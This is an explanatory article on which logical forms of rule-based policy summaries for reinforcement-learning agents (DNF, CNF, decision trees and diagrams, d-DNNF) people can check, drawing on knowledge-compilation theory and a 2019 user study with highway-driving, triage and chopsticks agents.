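# Which Logical Forms of a Policy Summary People Can Verify

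## What it takes to check a rule-based summary of an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. People also write policies by hand. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum, whose policy may include reversing when it meets stairs. A policy learned through reinforcement learning, however, is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, so people can't simply read it.

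A policy summary is a short description of when an agent takes which action. Many summaries consist of selected moments from the agent's behaviour, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term mainly for these. Others consist of logical rules, such as "the car merges left when the left lane is free and there is a car ahead". Unlike video clips, rules can be written in many equivalent forms, which give the same answer in every possible state, and software can convert one form into another. The forms differ in length and in which questions a computer can easily answer from them. Experiments are needed to find out whether the form also makes a difference to a person checking the rules, and these experiments are hard to compare unless we specify what the person is checking for.

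### One merging rule in several forms

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested how well people read such rules. One of their agents was a simulated highway driver that could slow down, speed up, merge left, merge right or do nothing. They described its traffic situation with yes-or-no statements: a vehicle is to my left, to my right, in front of me, behind me; my exit is next. A statement of this kind is a predicate. Write L, F and R for a car to the left, in front and to the right. The driver's summary of when it merges left is then

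(¬L ∧ F) ∨ (¬L ∧ R)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or" in the sense that allows both. A literal is a predicate or its negation, so F and ¬L are both literals. The formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "ands". Each bracket, called a term, is one situation in which the car merges: nothing to the left and a car in front, or nothing to the left and a car to the right.

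Someone has to define the predicates in a rule, for example by deciding how near a car must be to count as "to my left", but a reader of the finished rule sees only the words. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mobile-phone antennas, where an expert might call a signal "high" above 13 decibels while the agent's actions separate more cleanly at 10.

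Since both terms contain ¬L, ordinary algebra lets us take it out:

¬L ∧ (F ∨ R)

This is conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of "ors". The parts joined by "and" are called clauses, and a clause may be a single literal. Unlike the DNF, which lists the occasions for merging, the CNF lists the requirements: the left lane must be free, and there must be a car in front or to the right.

The terms of the original DNF overlap. With the left lane free and cars both in front and to the right, both terms hold. To make them exclusive, add ¬F to the last one:

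(¬L ∧ F) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬F ∧ R)

Now every state in which the car merges fits exactly one term. A more general version of this idea is called deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF). In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011, first published in 2002), Darwiche and Marquis define it by two conditions on a nested and/or formula: the branches of every "or" contradict one another, and the branches of every "and" share no predicates. The exclusive DNF meets both conditions, and so does the nested ¬L ∧ (F ∨ (¬F ∧ R)). The CNF above fails because F and R can both be true. A compiled form like d-DNNF is an equivalent rewriting of a formula, chosen so that a computer can answer certain questions quickly. Darwiche and Marquis expected people to read and write some forms, including CNF, "with some ease", but thought the most powerful compiled forms unsuitable for human readers. They left a formal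 account of readability outside the paper's scope.

A decision table drops the connectives and lists the states. Three predicates give eight rows:

| Car to the left (L) | Car in front (F) | Car to the right (R) | Merge left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |
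| yes | yes | yes | no |

The last four rows all end in "no", so a shorter table could combine them into one row, with a dash under both F and R to show that neither affects the result in that case.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an action. In this example, the tree has three tests. It tests L first, and if there is a car to the left, the agent doesn't merge. Otherwise it tests F, and if there is a car in front, the agent merges. Otherwise it tests R, and the agent merges if there is a car to the right. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose identical parts are combined. With L at the top, only the repeated end points can be combined, so the diagram also has three test nodes.

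If the tree starts with F, it needs four tests, because L must be tested in two places, once after "car in front" and once after "no car in front, but one to the right". The diagram needs only three, because both routes lead to the same test of L. In an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), the best-known kind, every path must also test the predicates in the same order, though a path may skip some.

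Trees have no such restriction on order. According to *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025), they also have the advantage for machine controllers that their tests can compare numbers, whereas an ordinary binary diagram needs the numbers broken into bits. However, numerical tests can contradict each other, so a path may describe no state, such as one that requires the temperature to be at most 19 and also above 20.

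Last, the "not" can go on a whole "or" instead of on a single predicate:

¬(L ∨ ¬(F ∨ R))

In words, neither of these statements is true: "there is a car to my left" and "there is neither a car in front of me nor a car to my right." Most people need a moment to understand this wording, but it is still the same rule, as anyone can confirm by working through the eight rows of the truth table.

### Three ways of checking it

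Suppose a passenger wants to know what the car will do right now, with the left lane free, nothing ahead and a car to the right. This is a single-case check, which means working out what the rules say for one given state. In the DNF, the (¬L ∧ F) term fails because F is false, but the other term holds, so the car merges. The passenger can stop at the first term that holds in the DNF, or at the first clause that fails in the CNF. With the table, the passenger finds the row for that state.

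A safety inspector instead asks whether the car ever merges into an occupied lane. This is a property check, which means deciding whether something holds in every state the rules cover. Here the property is that L is false whenever the rule gives "merge left". The CNF states this directly, since ¬L is one of its requirements. In the DNF the inspector has to check that every term contains ¬L, and in the full table that all four rows with a car to the left end in "no".

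Checking individual states verifies a property only if someone checks all of them, and the number of states doubles with each new predicate. Three predicates give 8 states, the driver's full list of five gives 32, and twenty would give more than a million. Finding a violation takes less work, since one bad state is enough. Booth and colleagues also built a faulty driver, which merges left when there is a car to the left and its exit is not next, or when there is no car in front. With E for "my exit is next", that is (L ∧ ¬E) ∨ ¬F. Of the four combinations of E and F that can occur with a car to the left, three make the faulty driver merge into that car. In the fourth, there is a car in front and the driver's exit is next, so the driver stays in its lane. An inspector who tried only that state might approve the driver.

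In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) take a related distinction from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton. A policy can be easy to understand in the sense that a person can reproduce its computation for one state, or in the sense that a person can read through all of it. A large decision tree may do well in the first sense and badly in the second, because working out a single action takes only one path from top to bottom, while checking a property may require reading most of the other paths too.

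Now suppose the car's future owner wants to validate the rules, which means judging whether everything they allow is what the owner wants. The well-behaved driver passes the inspector's test but may still fail this one. It moves left merely because there is a car to its right, even when the road ahead is empty, which some owners will find prudent and others annoying. It also merges left when its exit is next, because E does not occur in the rule, so it may miss an exit on the right. None of the five predicates concerns speed, so no rule built from them can make the car wait because a fast vehicle is approaching in the left lane. To notice any of this, the owner has to think of things the formula leaves out, and even a flawless reading of the formula won't supply them.

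Engineers draw a similar line between verification and validation. NASA's systems engineering guidance frames verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" Verification compares a product with its written requirements, while validation compares it with what the customer intended, in the setting where the customer will use it. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* reproduces an IEEE standard that defines validation partly as evidence that software will "solve the right problem". Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, apply the IEEE wording to robot policies stated in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that unfold over time. They call a specification invalid if some behaviour satisfies it but violates the user's intent. They add that some authors doubt whether verification and validation are separate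 activities.

Once the owner writes down a requirement such as "never merge left when my exit is next", that part of validation becomes a property check, which a computer can do. Hurley and colleagues rely on this for their experiment, where winning a simple game stands in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as completing a task safely. But a computer can't tell the owner which properties to write down from the formula alone. This matters in practice, and they quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than implementation errors.

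Engineers, then, count a property check as verification but not the owner's judgement. Everyday usage is looser, as is the usage in many studies of human readers. From here on, "verify" covers single-case checks, property checks and validation, unless the sentence names one of them.

### Misread rules and wrong rules

A person can form a false belief about the agent from a summary because they misjudge the rules, or because the rules misdescribe the agent, even if the person judges them correctly.

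A correct answer to a property check is weak evidence that someone has understood the rule. Someone who overlooks the inner "not" in ¬(L ∨ ¬(F ∨ R)) will believe that the car merges left exactly when there is no car on any of the three sides. This is wrong in all four states with a free left lane and correct in all four with an occupied one. The reader will therefore score 50% on single cases if the experimenter uses each state once, but will still answer the inspector's question correctly, because under both the rule and the misreading the car never merges into an occupied lane.

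The other failure can occur even when the reader reasons correctly. Suppose the real driver forces its way left when it is boxed in on all three sides, which happens in 1% of the states it meets. The summary ¬L ∧ (F ∨ R) agrees with the driver in the other 99%, so its fidelity, which is how often a summary agrees with the agent it describes, is excellent. But the reader concludes from the summary that the car never merges into an occupied lane, which is false.

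Measured fidelity is often far below 99%. Terra and colleagues ran trained agents for about 10,000 steps and counted how often rules derived from a summary picked the agent's own action. Rules from an earlier summary method, essentially the one that produced the DNF formulas for Booth and colleagues, did so 72.0% of the time on a task of tilting phone antennas and 42.8% of the time on LunarLander, a simulated moon landing. Part of the problem is that the predicates reduce continuous measurements to "high" and "low". States in which the agent acts differently can then have the same description, and no rule using those words can distinguish between them.

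Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, give a good example of how little reading a rule reveals about how well it matches an agent's behavior. They learned rules from two simulated warehouse robots that fetch shelves. They found the rules meaningful when they read them, and praised one in particular, which was to turn right when carrying a wanted shelf with a delivery point within reach. They also computed an activation rate, which is how often the rules yield an action when the robot performed it. The rate for the rules as a whole peaked at almost 30%, and the rate for turning right was low enough that they call the rules for that action less reliable. Even this measure is lenient, because it counts the actions the rules miss but not the wrong ones they recommend, so rules that recommended every action in every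 state would score 100%.

When the rules are themselves the policy, a fidelity error cannot arise, and misreading is the only one of the two errors left. When the rules are a second model fitted to an opaque policy, both errors are possible. Saulières lists 54 papers that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable model to an opaque one. For a fitted model, a study of readers will normally detect only misreading. Booth and colleagues, for instance, scored their participants against the formula on the screen. That is the right design for comparing logical forms, but a perfect score shows that a participant understood the formula, not necessarily the driver.

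### What the studies measure

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the obvious measure. Most studies of readers also measure response time and confidence, and some ask which version people prefer or how well they feel they understood what they read. Booth and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right, the time until the participant submitted the page, and confidence on a five-point scale. They analysed the three separately because nobody knows how to weight them in an overall readability score.

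Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that confidence and felt understanding reflect users' opinions, not whether an explanation works. They want studies to score what people can do with an explanation. One task they recommend is predicting the agent's next action, which is a single-case check. They concede that this check has limited value for long tasks, since an agent may take thousands of actions and a person can predict many of them without understanding what it is trying to do.

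Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the video game Ms. Pacman, using four kinds of explanation. One kind was a video of the agent in a similar situation, and another was a sentence describing its next action. People rated their understanding almost identically for these two, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, but they identified the goal 53.0% of the time with the video and 28.7% with the sentence, where guessing would give 25%. When they were "very confident" after reading the sentence, they were right 20.8% of the time. None of the explanations was a set of logical rules, and guessing at a goal leaves more room for false confidence than evaluating a formula does. Booth and colleagues found that confidence was associated with accuracy. The result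 is therefore a reason to distrust ratings that come without a test, but it does not show that readers of rules are generally overconfident.

Time is hard to interpret because a quick answer may mean that the form is clear or that the reader skipped the inner "not". In the Ms. Pacman study, correct answers took longer than wrong ones with the sentence explanations, presumably because people who stopped to think did better. There was no detectable difference with the other three kinds. Gyevnar and Towers list time as easy to measure but very noisy. It is more useful alongside accuracy. If two forms produce equally many correct answers and one takes half as long, the faster one is better for that task, though a form that speeds up single cases may not help the inspector.

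People can even prefer a form of explanation that makes their judgments less accurate. Terra and colleagues cite research in which people preferred text explanations to graphical ones regardless of expertise, and other research in which text led people to rely too much on an AI system.

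## How the logical form changes a rule's length and the questions it answers easily

Every form of the merging rule fits on a line or in a small table when the rule has three predicates, but with twenty, a two-line rule can take dozens of pages in another form. In their knowledge compilation map, Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen forms by how short they can be and which questions a computer can answer from them quickly. They advise engineers choosing a form for a program to list the questions the program must answer, then take the shortest form that makes all of them easy. The same advice would suit someone choosing a form for human readers if whatever is easy for a computer were also easy for a person.

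### How long the same rule can get

Darwiche and Marquis measure a rule's size by drawing it as a network of "and" and "or" nodes and counting the connecting lines. Form A is at least as succinct as form B if there is a polynomial p such that every rule α in form B has an equivalent β in form A with |β| ≤ p(|α|), where the bars denote size. In other words, converting a rule from B to A need never lengthen it beyond some fixed power of its original length. A can meet this definition even if the conversion doubles or squares a rule's length, which a human reader would certainly notice. The definition is meant to detect exponential growth, where adding one or two predicates to a rule can double its length. It also requires only that a short version exist, and finding that version may still take very long.

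Take a robot with ten joints, each with a main sensor and a backup. It moves only when every joint has at least one working sensor. Write x1 for "the main sensor on joint 1 works", y1 for "the backup on joint 1 works", and so on. In CNF, the rule for moving has 20 literals:

(x1 ∨ y1) ∧ (x2 ∨ y2) ∧ … ∧ (x10 ∨ y10)

A DNF lists situations in which the robot moves. Each term picks one working sensor per joint, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms of 10 literals each. No equivalent DNF has fewer terms, because there are 1,024 states in which exactly one sensor works on each joint, and no two of them can share a term. Suppose two of these states differ at joint 3, with the main sensor working in one and the backup in the other. A term that holds in both can't mention x3 or y3, so it also holds if both sensors on joint 3 fail, and the robot would move when it shouldn't.

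Now ask when the robot stays still. It does so when some joint has lost both sensors:

(¬x1 ∧ ¬y1) ∨ (¬x2 ∧ ¬y2) ∨ … ∨ (¬x10 ∧ ¬y10)

This time the rule has 20 literals in DNF but needs 1,024 clauses in CNF. The robot's behaviour is the same, and only the action we asked about has changed.

The length of a decision diagram depends on the order of the tests. If the pairs stay together, the diagram tests x1, then y1 if the main sensor has failed, and both ways of passing lead to the same test of x2, so the diagram needs only 20 decision nodes. If all ten main sensors come first, the routes can't merge this way, because the remaining tests depend on which of the 1,024 possible sets of main sensors has failed. The diagram then needs 2,046 decision nodes. Darwiche and Marquis show the same effect with a rule that requires x1 and y1 to agree, x2 and y2 to agree, and so on.

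Some rules are long in both CNF and DNF. One example is parity, the rule followed by a hallway light with ten switches that is on when an odd number of them are up. Flipping any switch changes the light, so a term that left out a switch would hold in one state with the light on and another with it off. Every term therefore has to mention all ten switches and covers a single state. The light is on in 512 of the 1,024 states, so the DNF needs 512 terms. The CNF needs 512 clauses, since each clause can exclude only one of the states with the light off. A decision diagram needs 19 nodes: one for the first switch and two for each of the other nine, to track whether the number of switches up so far is odd or even. A decision tree can't merge its branches, so it needs 1,023 tests.

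| Rule | CNF | DNF | OBDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves | 10 clauses, 20 literals | 1,024 terms, 10,240 literals | 20 nodes in a good order, 2,046 in a bad one |
| The robot stays still | 1,024 clauses, 10,240 literals | 10 terms, 20 literals | 20 nodes in a good order, 2,046 in a bad one |
| The light is on | 512 clauses, 5,120 literals | 512 terms, 5,120 literals | 19 nodes in any order |

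A diagram can be much larger than a DNF, even though it looks like the safe choice in this table. Darwiche and Marquis cite a family of rules about networks for which a DNF grows only moderately with the size of the network, while every OBDD grows exponentially, whatever order it tests the predicates in. The diagram still grows exponentially if each path can use its own order, as long as no path tests a predicate twice.

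The remaining form, d-DNNF, is never much longer than an OBDD, because every OBDD is a d-DNNF written in a different notation. The robot's rule for moving has a d-DNNF with 30 literals, in which (x1 ∨ y1) becomes (x1 ∨ (¬x1 ∧ y1)) and the other pairs change in the same way. But some short CNFs and some short DNFs have no short d-DNNF, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. None of these forms is always the shortest.

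### The questions on the map

Darwiche and Marquis call a question about a rule a query. They count a query as easy in a given form if a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the rule's length. The entries below are theirs, with the questions reworded for the merging driver. "No" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of problems most computer scientists consider hard is in fact easy.

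| Query | A reader's question | CNF | DNF | d-DNNF | OBDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the car ever merge left? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Validity | Does it merge left in every state? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Clausal entailment | Does it never merge left when L? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Implicant | Does it always merge left when ¬L ∧ F? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equivalence | Do two summaries agree in every state? | no | no | unknown | yes |
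| Model counting | In how many states does it merge left? | no | no | yes | yes |

The map includes two more queries. Listing all the states where the rule holds is easy in every form here except CNF, in the sense that the time depends on how many states there are to list. Deciding whether one rule holds only where another does is hard in all four forms, except when comparing two OBDDs that test the predicates in the same order, where it is easy.

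CNF and DNF have opposite entries in the first four rows. A DNF is consistent if at least one of its terms doesn't contradict itself. A CNF is valid, meaning true in all states, only if every clause contains some predicate and its negation. In both cases, the computer can check each term or clause separately.

The two conditions on d-DNNF make it easy to count the states in which the robot moves. One joint is written as (x1 ∨ (¬x1 ∧ y1)). If the main sensor works, the backup may or may not work, which gives two states. If the main sensor has failed, the backup must work, which gives one more. The branches exclude one another, so we can add their counts to get three. The joints share no predicates, so we can multiply the counts for all ten joints, and the robot moves in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of its 1,048,576 states. The terms of the long DNF overlap, so adding their counts would include many states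 more than once.

Someone with two summaries of an agent, perhaps from before and after further training, can find out whether anything has changed by checking if the summaries are equivalent. Once the order of the tests is fixed, each rule has only one fully merged OBDD, which is also the smallest, according to *Parameterized Complexity Of Representing Models Of MSO Formulas* (2026). Two such diagrams in the same order therefore describe the same behaviour exactly when they are identical. A computer can compare them in constant time, according to *The Language of Search* (2011), but a person would have to compare the drawings node by node. For d-DNNF, Darwiche and Marquis left open whether a quick, exact equivalence check exists, but they mention a quick randomised one.

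*Knowledge Compilation Meets Logical Separability* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a general pattern in which more succinct forms tend to make fewer operations easy. One exception is DNNF, the looser form that results from dropping d-DNNF's condition that "or" branches exclude one another. DNNF is more succinct than DNF, and every query on the map that is easy in DNF is also easy in DNNF, so a DNF can be much longer without making any further query easy. Qiu and colleagues also constructed a form that is as succinct as unrestricted and/or formulas but still makes consistency easy to check, though deciding whether a given formula belongs to this form is hard.

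The table also doesn't show how a rule's length affects checking time, because it measures time relative to the size of the rule in each form. Suppose someone asks whether the robot never moves when joint 4 has lost both sensors. This counts as an easy question for DNF, but answering it means checking that all 1,024 terms contain x4 or y4. The table has a "no" for this kind of question in CNF because the worst CNFs make it hard, but the robot's CNF has only ten clauses, and one of them, (x4 ∨ y4), shows that the answer is yes.

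### "Never" and "always" in the merging rule

The two middle rows of the table matter most to a safety inspector. "Never merges left when L" is a prohibition, and "always merges left when ¬L ∧ F" is an obligation.

Take the prohibition first, with the DNF from the highway example:

(¬L ∧ F) ∨ (¬L ∧ R)

As before, the inspector finds ¬L in both terms and can approve the rule. If a term lacked ¬L and didn't contradict itself, it would hold in some state with a car to the left, and that term alone would be enough to establish a violation. Prohibitions with several conditions work the same way. For "never merges left when there is a car to the left and the exit is next", every term must contain ¬L or ¬E.

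For the obligation, take the CNF:

¬L ∧ (F ∨ R)

The car merges when every clause is true. If the left lane is free (¬L) and there is a car in front (F), ¬L makes the first clause true and F makes the second one true, whatever the value of R. The inspector can verify that the car must merge in this situation by finding ¬L or F in each clause. A single clause with neither would refute the obligation. For example, the claim that the car always merges left when there is a car in front is false because the clause ¬L doesn't contain F. That clause can be false while F is true, and the car then stays in its lane.

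Both checks also happen to be easy the other way round, because ¬L is a clause of the CNF and (¬L ∧ F) is a term of the DNF. That is luck. Consider the exclusive version of the DNF, which describes the same behaviour:

(¬L ∧ F) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬F ∧ R)

Suppose an inspector asks whether the car always merges left when the left lane is free and there is a car to the right. It does, but neither term alone guarantees it. The first applies only if there is also a car in front, and the second only if there is none. The inspector has to notice that one of these must be true and that the two terms together cover both cases. This example has only two cases, but in a long DNF the number can double with each additional predicate.

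Trees and OBDDs let an inspector check both prohibitions and obligations. To check the prohibition, the inspector crosses out the "no" branch at every test of L and sees whether any route from the top still reaches "merge". To check the obligation, the inspector crosses out the "yes" branch at every test of L and the "no" branch at every test of F, then sees whether any route still reaches "don't merge". This works because no route tests a predicate twice, so every remaining route describes a possible state. If a diagram allows repeated tests, a route may require L to be both true and false, and the inspector may report a violation in a state that can't exist. Darwiche and Marquis found none of their queries easy for diagrams that allow repeated tests.

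### The faulty driver

In the examples so far, the property held or failed plainly. The faulty driver from Booth and colleagues is a better test of the difference between the forms. With E for "my exit is next", it merges left when

(L ∧ ¬E) ∨ ¬F

To check whether the driver ever merges into an occupied lane, an inspector looks for ¬L in each term. Neither term contains it. The first contains L, so the driver merges left when a car is there and the driver's exit isn't next. The second omits L, so the driver merges left whenever the road ahead is empty, even if a car is in the left lane. Either term alone reveals a fault and gives the inspector a state to report.

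Multiplying out the same rule gives the CNF:

(L ∨ ¬F) ∧ (¬E ∨ ¬F)

Here the inspector would look for the requirement ¬L and not find it. Its absence is suspicious but doesn't prove a fault, because several clauses can enforce a requirement together. For example, the CNF (¬L ∨ F) ∧ (¬L ∨ ¬F) has no clause that consists of ¬L alone, but it still forces L to be false. If F is false, the first clause requires ¬L, and if F is true, the second does.

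So the inspector has to search for a bad state. Setting L to true satisfies the clause (L ∨ ¬F) and leaves (¬E ∨ ¬F), which holds if the exit isn't next. With a car to the left and the exit not next, the driver merges. The search took one step because only one clause was left. With fifty clauses left, a choice that satisfies one clause may rule out the only way of satisfying another, and the inspector may have to go back and try another combination. Deciding whether any combination works is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known polynomial-time method.

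Setting L to true and simplifying is quick in every form that Darwiche and Marquis studied. They call this step conditioning, and it corresponds to a reader saying "suppose there is a car to my left". *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) adds to the map a form in which five of the queries are easy but conditioning isn't, and concludes that the form is therefore not a good target for compilation.

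CNF also makes some questions about this driver easy to answer. The inspector can tell that the driver always merges left when nothing is in front of it, because both clauses contain ¬F. The DNF gives this answer just as quickly, because ¬F is one of its terms. In a longer DNF, the answer could be spread over many terms, as in the exclusive version of the merging rule.

### Explaining both "acts" and "doesn't act"

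More recently, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) studied how hard it is to answer nine kinds of questions about both outcomes of a rule in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*. These include counting the states with a given outcome, finding conditions that are mandatory or forbidden for it, and finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision. All nine are easy for decision trees, but none is easy for DNFs or for decision lists, in which the first matching rule determines the outcome.

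DNF scores zero out of nine here, although it does well with several queries on the map, because Audemard and colleagues count a query as easy only if a computer can answer it quickly for both "acts" and "doesn't act". Finding what is mandatory for acting is easy in a DNF, since the condition has to occur in every term, but finding what is mandatory for not acting amounts to checking an obligation, which is hard. A reader who only asks "when do you merge left?" doesn't need both cases, so the score is too low for that reader's purposes. Some queries, such as counting, are hard even when only one of the two cases is needed.

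Their own example shows how a DNF can hide an obligation. It identifies common hollyhocks by four features: deciduous foliage (x1), heart-shaped leaves (x2), large flowers (x3) and a light green stem (x4). The rule has four terms:

(x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3) ∨ (x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4) ∨ (x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x4) ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4)

Every term contains x1, so foliage is clearly required. It is much harder to see that x1 and x2 together are always enough, because the reader has to combine three terms.

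Trees do well on both halves because each path to "merge" is a term of a DNF, and each path to "don't merge" becomes a clause of a CNF when negated. As Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, a computer can therefore turn a tree into either form in time proportional to the tree's size. Because a tree contains both forms, it must be long if either form must be. The robot's rule for moving has no DNF with fewer than 1,024 terms, so every tree for it has at least 1,024 paths that end in "move".

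A path in a tree can also include conditions that don't matter. In the merging tree that starts with L, one path to "merge" reads "no car to the left, no car in front, a car to the right". A reader may think the absence of a car in front is part of the reason, although ¬L ∧ R is enough. Unnecessary conditions are easy to remove, but there may be many ways to do it. Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 different reasons from which nothing more could be removed for one tree's classification of a single handwritten digit.

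So far the inspector has supplied the condition to check. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder task of finding one. An example is a set of literals that guarantees the agent acts, or guarantees it doesn't, and that loses this guarantee if any literal is dropped. Finding such a set takes polynomial time for a single decision tree, but finding the one with the fewest literals probably doesn't. Both tasks are hard for decision sets, which are collections of terms with a default answer. A decision set whose default is "don't act" is a DNF, and one whose default is "act" is the negation of a DNF, which amounts to a CNF.

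They also show that limiting the number of terms in a decision set makes the task easy, but limiting the length of each term does not. Easy here means that the time may grow very quickly with the number of terms but grows only polynomially with everything else. A computer can therefore handle a few long terms more easily than many short ones.

A term of a rule's DNF explains why the agent acted, and a term of the opposite rule's DNF explains why it didn't. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) proved in *Interpretable DNFs* that if every decision of either kind has an explanation with at most k literals, the rule has a DNF with at most kᵏ terms, no matter how many predicates there are. That is 4 terms for k = 2 and 27 for k = 3. The merging rule has k = 2, since the car merges because of ¬L ∧ F or ¬L ∧ R and stays in its lane because of L or ¬F ∧ ¬R. Explaining why the robot stays still takes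 only two literals, but explaining why it moves takes ten, so k = 10 and the bound is ten billion terms. In parity, every explanation has to mention every predicate.

DNFs alone can make both "always" and "never" claims easy to check. A full summary of the highway driver has one DNF for each of its five actions. If exactly one of the five rules holds in every state, then "always merges left when ¬L ∧ F" means that none of the other four actions ever occurs when ¬L ∧ F. The inspector can check these four prohibitions term by term, but must read the other four rules to do so. The method fails if the rules overlap or leave some states without an action.

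### What this predicts for human readers

These results suggest that the best form depends on the question. DNF should suit questions about prohibitions, and CNF should suit questions about obligations. A tree or diagram should suit a reader who has both kinds of question, provided it stays short. This hypothesis is derived from results about computation, none of which involved human readers.

There is some reason to expect this to carry over to people. When a question suits the form, a reader can check the terms or clauses one at a time and forget each afterward. Otherwise, the reader may have to keep several in mind and try combinations, which should also be harder for people.

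The theory describes how effort grows as rules get longer, but policy summaries are usually short. With the highway driver's five predicates, a computer can answer any of these questions by trying all 32 states. The difference between four terms and eight may matter a lot to a person, but the theory doesn't account for it. Darwiche and Marquis also start from formulas in which every "not" already applies to a single predicate. A computer can easily rewrite any and/or formula this way, so their map doesn't cover wordings like "neither of these statements is true".

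The hypothesis also concerns only property checks. Applying a rule to a single state is quick in all of these forms, so the map gives no reason to expect large differences in single-case checks. Booth and colleagues later used such single-case checks to test the hypothesis on people. A direct test would ask the same readers "never" and "always" questions about rules in both DNF and CNF. If the hypothesis is right, they should do better with DNF on "never" questions and with CNF on "always" questions. The gap should be largest for rules like the faulty driver's, where no single CNF clause answers the question.

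## The 2019 experiment with CNF, DNF, decision diagrams and other compiled forms

Darwiche and Marquis compared logical forms by what a computer can do with them and did not consider human readers. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah wanted to know whether it is worth translating a formula into another form before showing it to someone, and whether the properties that make a formula easy for a computer also make it easy for a person.

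Many researchers assumed that people find DNF easy to read. They had used it to summarise robot controllers, to build classifiers for experts and to model how consumers make decisions. Booth and colleagues therefore predicted that people would evaluate DNFs more accurately, faster and more confidently than other forms. Their data didn't support this, and they found few effects of any other form either. Perhaps the form of a short rule hardly matters to readers, or the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference.

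### From agents to questions

Besides the highway driver, they built agents that sort emergency patients by urgency, based on a published triage procedure, and agents that play chopsticks, a game in which players tap each other's hands to add fingers until a hand is out. Each domain had a good agent that behaved sensibly if not optimally and a bad one that made faulty or odd choices.

The researchers ran the agents in simulation and recorded each state and the agent's action. They identified which predicates were true in each state, then used a method by Hayes and Shah to produce a DNF for every action. They multiplied out the DNF to get a CNF, which they simplified with one program and compiled into d-DNNF with another. They also produced a DNF with mutually exclusive terms, an OBDD, and "inverted" forms, in which a "not" can apply to a whole group of statements.

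A formula counts as inverted if no more than half of the items in any group are negated. Suppose a rule requires that my exit is next, no vehicle is in front of me and no vehicle is behind me. Two of these three items are negated, so the inverted version puts them under a single negation and reads "my exit is next, and neither of these is true: a vehicle is in front of me, a vehicle is behind me". Booth and colleagues made inverted versions of the DNF, the CNF and the d-DNNF, which brought the total to eight forms.

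Participants saw all eight as indented lists in English, without logical symbols. In this style, the DNF of the merging rule reads roughly as follows:

- one or both of:
  - both:
    - a vehicle is not to my left
    - a vehicle is in front of me
  - both:
    - a vehicle is not to my left
    - a vehicle is to my right

The decision diagram that tests L, then F, then R becomes another list, once we leave out the branches that end in "don't merge":

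- both:
  - a vehicle is not to my left
  - one or both of:
    - a vehicle is in front of me
    - both:
      - a vehicle is not in front of me
      - a vehicle is to my right

This list is also a d-DNNF, so two of the eight forms can look identical to a reader when the rule is this small.

Each question paired a list with a scenario, and participants decided whether the agent would take a given action, such as a purple car speeding up. To answer, they had to work out which predicates were true in the scenario and then apply the rule to them. For the good agents, each of the eight forms had two scenarios in each of the three domains, for a total of 48 questions. The bad agents appeared in only four forms (DNF, exclusive DNF, d-DNNF and the inverted CNF), with one scenario per domain, for another 12 questions.

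Booth and colleagues recruited 25 participants at MIT, aged 19 to 66. Eighteen were native English speakers. The participants rated their familiarity with logic at 3.6 out of 5 on average. Each answered all 60 questions, in an order that varied from person to person, and the session took about an hour.

### Two forms that were too long

Booth and colleagues also planned to test the full list of models, which spells out every state in which the rule holds, and smooth d-DNNF (sd-DNNF), a d-DNNF in which the branches of every "or" mention the same predicates. They dropped both after pilot studies because participants were unwilling to engage with such long formulas.

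It is easy to see how these forms get long. The faulty driver's merging rule, (L ∧ ¬E) ∨ ¬F, has three literals. Its full list of models has five terms with three literals each:

(L ∧ ¬E ∧ F) ∨ (L ∧ E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (L ∧ ¬E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (¬L ∧ E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬E ∧ ¬F)

Smoothness adds length in a stranger way. In the d-DNNF ¬L ∧ (F ∨ (¬F ∧ R)), one branch of the "or" mentions R and the other doesn't. To make the formula smooth, a computer adds R to the shorter branch in a way that changes nothing:

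¬L ∧ ((F ∧ (R ∨ ¬R)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))

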